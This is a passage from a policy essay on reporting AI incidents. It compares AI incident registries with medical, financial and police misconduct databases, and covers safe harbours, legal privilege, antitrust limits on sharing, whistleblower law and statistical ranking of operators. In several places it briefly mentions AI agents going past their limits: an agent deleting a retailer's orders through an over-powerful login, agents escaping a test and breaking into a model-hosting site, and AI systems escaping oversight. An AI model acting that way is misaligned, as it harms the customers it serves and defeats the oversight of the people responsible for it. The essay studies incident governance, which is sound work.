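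The chance of discovery also differs between incidents. The retailer noticed that four months of orders had disappeared, so the software firm could hide little by staying silent. But if an agent copied customers' data, the chance of anyone finding out might be 0.01. Silence would then cost the firm $0.6 million on average, and it would not report even if there were no penalty and q were 0.05. Firms may therefore use a safe harbour mostly to report incidents that would have come out anyway.

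### Safe harbours for AI reports

Nobody knows realistic values of p, q or L for AI companies, which is a good reason to start small. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Near misses would be a sensible place to begin, because L is close to zero when nobody has been hurt, and a regulator can then encourage reports by reducing its own penalties without changing the rules of evidence.

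IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had earlier proposed a safe harbour from liability as part of a wider regulatory regime. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as they took part in good faith. The threat of losing the bond would give members a financial reason to report incidents, but only if someone could find out when a member had hidden one.

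In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Without some protection for reports, the system would have to rely on companies that have little to fear from lawsuits or that expect their incidents to become public anyway.

### Keeping the analysis out of court

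A regulator that waives its own fine still can't stop a patient from suing. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 deals with lawsuits through privilege, a legal rule that keeps a document from being used as evidence. American hospitals may send accounts and analyses of errors to federally listed patient safety organisations, which compare errors across many hospitals. Courts generally can't order a hospital to hand over material it prepared for and sent to such an organisation. The hospital must also keep this material confidential and can be fined for disclosing it.

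The privilege doesn't cover medical charts, bills or other original records, or anything the hospital keeps separately from its patient safety system. Suppose a surgeon cuts an artery. The patient's lawyer can read the operation notes and question the surgeon under oath about what she did, but can't get the memo in which colleagues conclude that the operating room was short of a nurse and that the same thing nearly happened twice before. A narrow exception allows disclosure in criminal cases after a judge has examined the material in private.

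State law often requires a hospital to write an incident report, which the hospital may also want to use in its protected system. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over whether the hospital can then withhold the report. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not shield the kind of report that state rules required it to keep. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court softened its position and allowed a hospital to keep its material in the protected system as long as it met its duties to the state. Florida's Supreme Court sided with patients in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), partly because the state constitution gives them a right to see records of medical errors.

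Federal courts have been friendlier to hospitals. In 2024 an appeals court ruled in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document can remain privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose. After two decades of the Act, lawyers in different states may still reasonably give hospitals different advice.

AI companies would face the same problem if they shared an analysis that doubled as a legally required report. SB 53's exemption from the public records law is weaker than a privilege, because a court might still order the developer to produce its own copy. A statute could avoid much of the dispute by requiring two documents. The first would be a short factual report giving the time of the incident, the model version, the agent's permissions and what the agent did. The second would be legally protected and would contain the engineers' analysis of why the incident happened and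 what might have prevented it.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Privilege may seem to reward wrongdoing, because a company that injures someone can refuse to show that person its own detailed account of how it happened. The usual reply is that the law protects only the report, and anyone can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence.

The reply is fairly convincing when an injured person knows about the injury and can find the facts without the report. Without the privilege, the company might never have written the analysis, so the plaintiff may lose nothing that would otherwise have existed. In this case, q equals p in the formula. For example, a patient who wakes from surgery with a new injury can consult the chart, have another doctor examine the injury, and question the surgeon.

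Someone harmed by an AI agent often has much less evidence. The retailer knows that its orders are gone, but the software firm and the developer hold the agent's instructions and the list of commands it sent. If they delete those logs after 30 days, the protected analysis may contain the only surviving account. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring agent may not even suspect that anything went wrong. Protecting the report but not the facts will not help these people unless the company must also keep its logs, tell those affected and give them the relevant records. GovAI's proposed data-preservation rules would therefore make safe harbours fairer, though they would not cover the software firm.

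It also helps to separate facts from analysis from the beginning. Hoefer lists what federal agencies ask companies for in their October guidance on control incidents, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. Logs are facts, and the root-cause analysis is the natural thing to protect. What the engineers knew is harder to classify. If one of them noticed in March that the agent's login was too powerful, a lawyer should be able to question her about it under oath, even if she also wrote it in a protected memo.

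Legal privilege can keep incident reports from regulators as well as plaintiffs. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to give the state's pharmacy regulator reports from Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, on medication errors involving three pharmacists. The regulator was trying to decide whether to discipline them. One solution is to give the regulator the facts of every serious incident and leave only the analysis with an independent body like NASA. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that they aren't punished for looking for problems. This would suit frequent minor failures, but a regulator investigating a serious breach needs to know whose AI agent was involved.

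Protection should also exclude companies that hide an incident until a journalist asks about it, falsify their logs, or keep reporting a fault they have not tried to fix. The pilots' waiver has versions of most of these limits. It doesn't cover pilots who break a rule deliberately or who crash, so it is hard to argue that it protects wrongdoers.

### Lawsuits by the subject of a report

A track-record registry names people and firms, and they may sue whoever reported them. The best-known American case began in the small town of Astoria, Oregon, where a surgeon, Timothy Patrick, turned down a partnership in the main clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic later took part in a hospital review of his work, and he resigned, expecting to lose his privileges. He sued under antitrust law, arguing that the clinic's doctors had used the review to get rid of a competitor. A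 jury awarded him $650,000, which the law tripled to $1.95 million.

Congress passed the 1986 Act after that verdict, while the case was still moving through the courts. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for Patrick in *Patrick v. Burget*. The Act didn't apply to his case, but it protects later reviewers from most claims for damages if they meet four conditions. They must:

- reasonably believe that they are acting to improve the quality of care;
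- make a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or another procedure that is fair in the circumstances;
- reasonably believe that the facts justify the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. A doctor can still seek an injunction, or damages under civil rights law, and the government can still sue.

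The immunity is strong enough to protect reviewers with bad motives. A Dallas jury awarded the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner more than $360 million after a hospital temporarily restricted his privileges. The trial judge cut the award heavily, and in 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the rest. It held that immunity depends on whether the reviewers' beliefs were objectively reasonable, so hostility towards Poliner would not remove it. This spares hospitals a trial over each reviewer's private motives, but it also protects a competitor who takes part in a review for selfish reasons, as long as the facts reasonably support the decision.

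Under the Act, nobody who reports to the NPDB is liable in a civil suit for the report itself unless they know that the information is false. New York gives more protection to firms that report on stockbrokers. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm must file a form explaining why, and the state's highest court held in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007) that the broker can't sue for defamation over it, even if the firm lied. This lets firms report frankly, but a broker whose former employer lies on the form has to rely on regulators to punish the firm.

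The NPDB's rule would suit an AI registry better than New York's, but an AI law should also withdraw immunity from reporters who are reckless about the truth. For example, a developer might close the software firm's account and file a false report because an automated system flagged the account. If nobody had read the logs, nobody at the developer would know that the report was false.

### Can competitors pool what they know?

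American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Telling a competitor that an agent escaped through a badly configured network would probably pass that test easily, but Felstead worries that uncertainty alone may deter cautious companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only models already available to the public. Felstead suggests this may have been because sharing unreleased ones might have attracted regulators' attention.

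Sharing the names of bad customers is riskier, but in *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange lists of customers who were behind with their bills. The companies had not agreed on how to treat those customers, and each made its own decisions about credit. AI developers could probably share accurate records of deployers if each developer also decided for itself how to respond. They would face much more legal risk if they agreed not to supply any firm with two entries in the registry.

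Companies already have some ways to reduce their antitrust risk. A law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But the government made the legal position less clear in December 2024, when it withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It has since asked for views on a replacement, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, urged it to presume that genuine AI research and testing ventures help competition.

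The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July, would create an explicit legal exemption for companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. These include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape oversight or control. Sharing would have to be the "exclusive purpose" of the activity, though an insubstantial part of it could serve other aims. Companies that receive information would have to use it for security and have internal controls against other uses.

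The Hugging Face breach would fit the bill's list of risks, but the retailer's lost orders probably would not. The exemption is also an affirmative defence, so a company must prove in court that it qualifies, whereas the 1986 Act presumes that medical reviewers qualify for its protection. The exemption does not cover boycotts. Developers could use it to warn one another about a customer who was stealing their models, but it would not protect them if they agreed to drop that customer. The bill also does not protect shared information from use in other lawsuits, so it would not help a developer worried about being sued by people its agent had harmed.

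A separate part of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the release or development of AI, after notifying the Justice Department's antitrust chief. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove that they qualified, or if the agreement seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. One supporter, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent", though they may have others. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced (FastDemocracy, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to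 defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Most of the opposition concerns agreements to slow down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies that agree to delay new models may also protect themselves from competition. On 18 September a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact of this kind. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (2026), a commentary generated by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt, describes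 the public evidence as suggestive but short of proof.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

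These objections are much weaker against sharing incident records. A company that learns how a competitor's agent escaped can still release its own model whenever it likes. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have also exchanged safety information since March 2025 without a special exemption. Guidance would probably be enough if it approved the exchange of incident facts and ruled out talk of prices, release dates and joint refusals to supply. If Congress wants to legislate, it could pass the bill's provision on sharing and leave the one on slowing down for a separate vote.

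### Employees who report their employer

Company-level protections do little for an engineer whose managers have decided not to report a danger. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report each month on what they are doing about it.

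These rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw an alarming message would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. Neither law would clearly have helped an OpenAI employee who wanted to report the German wiki incident, because no American law plainly required the company to disclose it, and stray posts on a hobby site are far from catastrophic. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to the press, where some employees took their complaints.

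The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Someone with reasonable grounds to believe a report is true can go straight to a regulator. If her employer later punishes her, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports of breaches of the Act in November 2025.

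The engineer at the software firm would still have little protection in either the United States or Europe. Her employer isn't a frontier developer, and giving an agent a login with too much access to a shop's database may not break any law. To protect her, legislators would have to extend the rules to deployers' staff and to cover honest reports of unsafe operation even when nobody has committed an offence.

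## Who may consult the records, and what a past record predicts

The software firm's next customer can learn about the lost orders from the registry only if allowed to read the entry. Access rules differ widely between registries, and a rule that suits one use of a record often prevents another.

| Access | Example | What a reader can do | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | BrokerCheck | Check a named broker before handing over savings | Keeping a doubtful complaint from the public |
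| Approved bodies only | NPDB | Check a named doctor before granting privileges or a licence | A patient checking a surgeon before an operation |
| Members only | Frontier Model Forum | Test a model against a weakness that another member found | Deployers and customers learning of the weakness |
| Published without names | The NPDB's public file | Count payments by year, state and type of error | Checking any particular doctor |

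The NPDB's rules are stricter than the table suggests, because access also depends on which law covers a record. According to the NPDB's list of who may query, a state fraud investigator can look up a doctor's licensing actions and criminal convictions but not malpractice payments or hospital suspensions. Hospitals in one chain may share a query response only if they have a single medical staff and one decision-making body; otherwise each must make its own query, according to the NPDB's *When Can Query Responses Be Shared Within a Health Care System?* Yet 19 states publicly disclose which doctors have had malpractice payments, according to *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023).

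Removing names, as the NPDB's *Public Use Data File* does, protects doctors fairly well because there are so many of them, but it would protect AI developers much less. Anyone who read an anonymous account of agents escaping from a test and breaking into a site that hosts AI models would know whose agents they were.

### What hospitals do with the answers

The law requires hospitals to query the NPDB but lets them decide what to do with the answer. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National Practitioner Data Bank Reports to Hospitals* (1995) sampled 400 occasions between March 1992 and February 1994 when a hospital's query had turned up a report, and received 257 usable replies. Hospital officials called 83% of the reports useful, but only 28% contained anything the hospital didn't already know. Without the report, the hospital would have made a different decision in only 2% of cases.

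Three quarters of the reports had little chance of changing a decision because they arrived too late, repeated what the hospital already knew, or concerned a practitioner about whom it had no decision to make. Another 24% arrived in time with new information, but the hospital did what it would have done anyway. That may have been sensible if the new information was a small settlement from years before.

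The 2% could also understate the registry's influence. An applicant who expects the hospital to check has good reason to disclose past problems, and the hospital then learns nothing new from the report. Some unfit doctors may not apply. The inspector general raised both possibilities but did not measure either.

*The role of the National Practitioner Data Bank in the credentialing process* (Waters, Warnecke and colleagues, 2006), a later survey of NPDB users, found larger effects. Between 5% and 30% of applications from people with reports were not granted "as requested". In 3% to 7% of cases, the institution had decided before the report arrived. The first range does not show how often the report was the reason, since a hospital that already knew about a suspension might have refused anyway.

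NPDB's *A Success Story*, a promotional leaflet that apparently draws on the same survey, gives a more relevant figure. Users said they would have decided differently in 9% of cases without the report. This is higher than the inspector general's 2%, perhaps partly because the survey covered licensing boards as well as hospitals. Both figures depend on officials guessing what they would have done.

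The government then used such guesses to measure the registry's success. *National Practitioner and Health Care Integrity/Protection Data Banks*, a federal assessment from 2006, reports that information from the NPDB led to 44,500 decisions limiting a practitioner's work in 2005, or about one for every 80 queries. The agency estimated this figure from the number of reports it sent out and the share that users said had mattered.

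The 2006 survey suggests that most reports do much less damage than Doe's lawyer described, since at least 70% of applications involving a report were approved as requested. But in 2005 the NPDB received over 17,000 reports of malpractice payments and only about 900 on hospital privileges, and a hospital may well be more forgiving of a surgeon whose insurer settled a claim than of one who resigned during an investigation.

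Malpractice payments are also the hardest records for hospitals to get elsewhere, because insurers seldom release them unless the law requires it. *NPDB Eligible Users Survey Results* (Singh and Stahl, 2016) presents a 2014 survey in which 31% of organisations said that their queries gave them new information more than half the time. They most often named malpractice reports as the source.

### Does one malpractice payment predict another?

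Many doctors regard a malpractice claim as bad luck. If they are right, a hospital cannot use an applicant's past malpractice payments to predict future claims.

Studdert and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, used the NPDB to examine 66,426 malpractice payments on behalf of 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. Doctors with two or more payments made up about 1% of all doctors but accounted for 32% of the payments. If the payments had fallen at random on the country's roughly 880,000 doctors, those with two or more would have accounted for only about 7%. Compared with doctors who had one payment, those with three had three times the risk of another, and their chance of another within two years was 24%.

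Hyman and colleagues tested the bad-luck theory more directly. They grouped doctors by their payments from 2009 to 2013 and counted how many had another payment in the next five years.

| Payments, 2009–2013 | Doctors | Share with a payment, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37.0% |

In 10,000 simulations that assigned payments at random to the doctors in each state, an average of 16 doctors nationwide had three or more payments in five years. The actual number was 883.

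The link between past and later payments was no stronger in the 19 states that disclose payments, so it probably doesn't arise because lawyers are quicker to sue doctors they know have paid before. Specialty doesn't explain it either. In Illinois, one earlier payment roughly tripled the risk of another for surgeons and other high-risk specialists, and quadrupled it for all other doctors.

Some doctors may accept more dangerous cases within their specialty. Boodman (2016) reports that a commentator from Florida State University raised this objection to Studdert's study, and that Studdert conceded the point but thought substandard care was the obvious explanation for the rest. Hyman and colleagues add that some doctors attract claims because they communicate badly. A payment can therefore predict another payment without showing that the doctor is bad at medicine. This distinction matters more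 to a hospital than to an insurer.

Even a strong predictor can make a poor hiring rule. If every hospital in 2014 had refused doctors with a payment in the previous five years, Hyman and colleagues' figures imply that hospitals would have turned away 39,915 doctors, 86% of whom had no payment in the next five years. They would also have kept 83% of the doctors who did have a payment in the next five years, because those doctors had no recent one. It makes more sense to use a record to decide whom to question or supervise.

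Recent payments also predict more than older ones. Doctors with a payment in the past five years, but none in the five years before that, had a 12.2% chance of another in the next five. For those whose only payments were between five and ten years old, the chance was 8.4%, still about three times the 2.8% for doctors with none in either period. An AI registry that deleted entries after five years, as MATCH does, would probably lose some useful information, though that loss may be justified by giving firms a chance to start again.

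### Advisers and police officers who find new jobs

BrokerCheck is open to everyone, so it offers a test of what happens when employers and customers can easily see a bad record. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used it to follow about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Many disclosures on BrokerCheck don't indicate wrongdoing, so the paper counted only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. By this measure, 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those had offended more than once.

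Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They were still much more likely to do so than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so the difference doesn't just reflect where they worked. BrokerCheck omits complaints that arbitrators have deleted, so some advisers with no recorded misconduct may have committed it.

About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. Their new employers tended to pay less, employ more people with records and be slower to fire them for new offences. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary savers, and in counties with older and less educated residents. If AI deployers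 followed the same pattern, those rejected by large, careful buyers would end up working for small businesses that had never heard of the registry.

Police departments have less excuse, since checking an applicant's past is part of their job. *The Wandering Officer* (Grunwald and Rappaport, 2020) covers all 98,000 full-time officers who worked in Florida over thirty years, at almost 500 agencies. In a typical year, nearly 1,100 working officers (about 3%) had previously been fired from a law-enforcement or corrections job. TribLive's *Study* quotes Grunwald as saying such officers "tend to get fired about twice as often as others". The state licensing board also received more complaints about them, including for violence and sexual misconduct.

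Grunwald and Rappaport doubted that the main reason was new employers watching fired officers more closely and so catching more offences. They also found that age, education and the hiring agency's training requirements were little help in predicting which fired officers would do well in a new job. Officers who had held and voluntarily left another job since being fired did somewhat better. About 7% of them were fired from the new job within three years, compared with 11% of those who came straight from a dismissal. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis of a smaller sample that accounted for the agencies' characteristics.

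Some agencies don't read the records or hire despite what they find. A police supervisor in Independence, Ohio, had concluded that Tim Loehmann could not make good decisions under stress, and the department let him resign. Cleveland's police hired him without reviewing his personnel file, and he later shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice. In Texas, a drug task force ran a background check on Tom Coleman, learned that a previous employer considered him a discipline problem, and hired him anyway. His uncorroborated testimony was the evidence against about fifty people in the town of Tulia. Most received long sentences before he was discredited, and the governor pardoned them in 2003.

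Grunwald and Rappaport give several reasons why a police chief might hire someone like Coleman. The chief may not know the officer's history, or may know it and think that a fired officer will try harder. A poor department may have no better applicants. A trained officer can start sooner than a recruit and saves the department the cost of the police academy. If the officer hurts someone, the settlement may come out of another budget. A registry reveals the officer's history, and statistics like these help counter the belief that a fired officer will try harder, but neither gives a poor town more applicants or makes the department pay its own settlements. A retailer choosing the cheapest software firm may be in a similar position.

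### The federal police database that closed in 2025

The US government briefly had a registry for its own police. The Justice Department launched the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database in December 2023 under an order from President Biden. Federal agencies had to report serious misconduct by their officers and check the database when hiring or promoting. State and local police could choose whether to take part.

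The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Deactivates the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database* (2025) reports that the 94 agencies participating in the database employed about 148,000 officers, of whom 4,011 had a record. In the first eight months of 2024, the agencies made 9,985 searches, 25 of which found that an applicant to one agency had a record at another.

One match in 400 searches is a low yield, but it doesn't prove the database was useless. Officers with records may have stopped applying to other federal agencies, or moved to city police forces that never searched it. Each match might also have prevented a serious mistake, though the figures don't show what the agencies did after a match.

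President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the database closed. Agencies could no longer search it or add records, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *National Law Enforcement Accountability Database*. In 2020, Trump had himself ordered the creation of a national database of police misconduct (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *EO 14148 rescinds executive order that established a database*). Several civil rights groups sued the Justice Department in September 2026 for records of the decision to close the database. By then, the department had gone more than ten months without producing any. Gans (2026) announced the suit for one of the groups in *Nonprofits Sue DOJ Over Refusal to Provide Public Records*.

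An association of state standards bodies still runs a separate index of officers who have lost their police licences. It is a poor replacement, because states seldom revoke licences and don't always report the revocations. Georgia revoked 562 licences in 2015 and reported none of them to the index.

The NPDB has lasted much longer, partly because Congress created it by statute and its users pay for it. The early-warning system that the White House task force is planning for AI companies would be as easy to abolish as the police database unless Congress puts it into law.

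### Comparing two AI operators

Suppose a buyer uses an AI registry to compare two operators. The figures here are invented. Operator A has reported 3 incidents in 0.5 million tasks, and operator B has reported 12 in 4 million. A's raw rate is 6 incidents per million tasks and B's is 3, so B looks twice as safe.

But three incidents are too few to say much. By chance alone, an operator with that record could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 1.2 to 17.5 per million. A common remedy is a shrinkage estimate, which pulls each operator's rate towards the average for its industry, and pulls hardest on those with the least experience:

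estimated rate = (a + x) / (b + E)

Here x is the number of incidents, E is the number of tasks in millions, and a and b represent what the buyer expects before seeing the operator's record. With a = 2 and b = 1, the buyer starts by assuming 2 incidents per million tasks and gives that assumption as much weight as a record of a million tasks. The estimate is (2 + 3) / (1 + 0.5) = 3.3 incidents per million tasks for A and (2 + 12) / (1 + 4) = 2.8 for B, so B still looks safer, but only slightly.

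Shrinkage corrects for luck but can't correct for missing reports. Suppose that A reports 90% of its incidents and B only 30%:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 3 | 12 |
| Tasks, in millions | 0.5 | 4 |
| Raw rate per million tasks | 6 | 3 |
| Shrinkage estimate | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Share of incidents reported | 90% | 30% |
| True rate per million tasks | 6.7 | 10 |

The registry reverses the true order, so a buyer who trusted it would choose the more dangerous operator, and A would lose business because it reported more honestly. B's 30% reporting rate is plausible, since Waters and Warnecke's survey found that 60% to 75% of reportable actions never reached the NPDB.

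If the buyer knew each operator's reporting share, r, they could account for it by replacing E with r × E in the formula. The estimates would then be 3.4 for A and 6.4 for B, which puts the operators in the correct order. In practice the buyer would have to rely on auditors to estimate r. If the auditors couldn't estimate it, the registry would do better to publish no ranking.

The calculation also needs a count of tasks. Bettis and colleagues could not work out true rates of surgical error from the NPDB because it doesn't record how many operations surgeons perform. An AI registry could get its count from the developers' billing records, which an operator can't easily inflate. The registry should also compare each operator with others that do similar work. Neurosurgeons are four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another malpractice payment, and an operator whose agents clean up live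 databases will probably have more accidents than one whose agents draft letters.

Small operators are especially hard to judge. If the firm that lost the retailer's orders had completed 10,000 tasks, its raw rate would be 100 incidents per million tasks, but its shrinkage estimate would be only 3. That estimate assumes operators are fairly alike. If they differed as much as doctors do, one incident would be much stronger evidence, and the estimate would be about 7. Nobody can choose between these two estimates until a registry has collected several years of records on many operators. Even then, some older incidents would involve models that the operators had since replaced.

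### Who would query an AI registry?

Model suppliers would probably query the registry most often, since they could check every business that opens an account. A supplier that found the entry on the lost orders could still accept the firm but require a person to approve deletions, or limit the agent to test data for the first few months. Refusal would make sense if a firm had had several recent incidents and changed nothing after them.

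The nearest thing to this today is the exchange of warnings among the largest developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists "potential threat actors" among the information members may share, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. A customer who used paid accounts to train a copy of a supplier's model might count as one, if breaking the supplier's terms is unauthorised access. The software firm would not, because it was entitled to use the model and was only careless. Neither the update nor Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions any way for a suspected customer to see a warning or answer it. That may be reasonable for a hostile state's hackers, who would benefit from knowing what the developers had noticed, but not for an ordinary business.

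Business buyers need the records as much as suppliers do, but it is harder to decide how to give them access. Hospitals are easy to register because they are few and licensed, whereas almost any company might want to hire an AI agent, and a competitor could pose as a customer to look up a rival's mistakes. The registry could let the software firm authorise a search and then send the result straight to the buyer, so that the firm couldn't alter it. If the firm refused, the buyer would have a reason to look elsewhere. A buyer who found the entry could ask whether the firm now uses separate logins, and insist on a backup before work starts.

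Insurers could use the same entry to set a premium, or to refuse cover until the firm limits what its agents can delete. They are also well placed to choose values for a and b, because they see claims from many operators, including some for incidents that operators never reported to the registry. Like malpractice insurers, though, they would mainly see incidents that cost somebody money.

Regulators would use the records to decide whom to inspect first. They should be careful about choosing the operators with the most reports, since this could send inspectors to an operator that reports its incidents fully and not to one that leaves them out. They should also inspect some operators at random and closely examine any large one that has reported almost nothing.

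Congress made hospitals responsible for what they would have learned by checking the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). A similar rule could apply to model suppliers and insurers, which vet firms every day, but it would be harsh on a shopkeeper who hires one AI agent a year. For shopkeepers, it might be enough if the firm had to show them proof that a supplier or insurer had already checked it.

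## Whether shared records make anyone safer

A retailer that finds a registry entry about a software firm's system losing orders may hire another firm and avoid the same accident. But if the software firm then gets work from a shop that never checks the registry, the accident may happen there instead. To find out whether a registry makes people safer, researchers have to count harm across everyone the firm might work for, using a method that doesn't depend on the registry's own reports.

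### Telling candour from harm

Since 2003, hospital staff in England have reported errors and near misses to a national system. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports from acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005 combined. In 2013 alone there were 1,093,091. The number rose because staff had got used to reporting, not because hospitals had become dozens of times more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, warn that counts of AI incidents can also rise because more incidents are reported, even if AI has not become more dangerous.

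A fall in harm after a registry opens can mislead too, because safety was often improving anyway. In the early 1990s a programme in Cleveland, Ohio, began publishing hospitals' death rates. A study of hospitals in the region found that deaths from most of the conditions it covered then declined. A later study found that deaths had fallen about as fast in the rest of Ohio, which had no such programme. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016) review both studies in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*.

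A convincing study needs a comparison group that the registry doesn't reach and an independently measured outcome, such as deaths in hospital records or faults found by inspectors. Few registries have started in a way that makes this possible, because governments usually open them to everyone on the same day.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crash helped persuade the government to set up the confidential reporting system that NASA now runs for pilots.

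The case is good evidence that failing to share a warning can kill people, but not of how many crashes sharing has prevented since. NASA's alerts lead to specific fixes. For example, if two navigation points have names that sound alike, NASA can alert the authority that named them, and anyone can later check whether it renamed one. It is much harder to work out how many pilots would otherwise have flown to the wrong point, or whether any would have crashed.

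Many American airlines also run their own programmes. In some, employees report mistakes to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the federal regulator. In others, analysts study flight-recorder data from ordinary flights to find problems such as aircraft approaching the runway too fast. The government and the industry pool some of this information and use it to choose safety improvements. Their joint body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, reported that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

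The reports probably contributed something to that fall. But over the same decade airlines also installed better terrain warning systems and replaced older aircraft. All the large airlines were improving together, so there was no obvious group to compare them with.

Flight recorders solve part of the measurement problem because they capture events whether or not pilots report them. If pilots report twice as many fast approaches while the recorders show fewer, pilots have become more candid and flying has become safer. Logs of AI agents' actions could serve the same purpose, provided someone other than the reporting company can sample them.

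Hospitals offer a more direct test of whether organisations that report more are safer. Howell and colleagues compared English hospital trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with a standard measure of deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The typical trust filed 5.87 reports for every 100 admissions. Reporting rates and deaths were practically uncorrelated (−0.01). Patients' ratings of their care were not significantly related to reporting either.

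Staff attitudes were slightly more closely related to reporting rates. Trusts tended to report more where staff said management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and less where staff said management punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, but they support Howell and colleagues' advice that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. A high rate can come from many errors or from honest staff, and the two effects may cancel out.

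The study doesn't show that reporting is useless, because the national system used the reports to send safety warnings to hospitals generally, including those that reported little. If a warning about a confusing drug label prevented deaths everywhere, comparing high and low reporters would not reveal the benefit. Researchers would have to compare hospitals that had received the warning with hospitals that had not yet received it.

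### Keeping dangerous people out

Track-record registries should make people safer by keeping dangerous people out of jobs where they can do harm. The studies of the NPDB described earlier measured hospitals' decisions and doctors' later malpractice payments, not patients' health. Since the NPDB opened everywhere at once in 1990, researchers can't compare hospitals with and without it. They might compare hospitals that had hired many doctors from other states before then with those that had hired mostly local ones. The first group stood to learn more from a national registry, so if the registry protected patients, complication rates should have fallen faster at those hospitals after 1990. The effect might still be too small to see, since most applicants have no reports and reports seldom changed hospitals' decisions.

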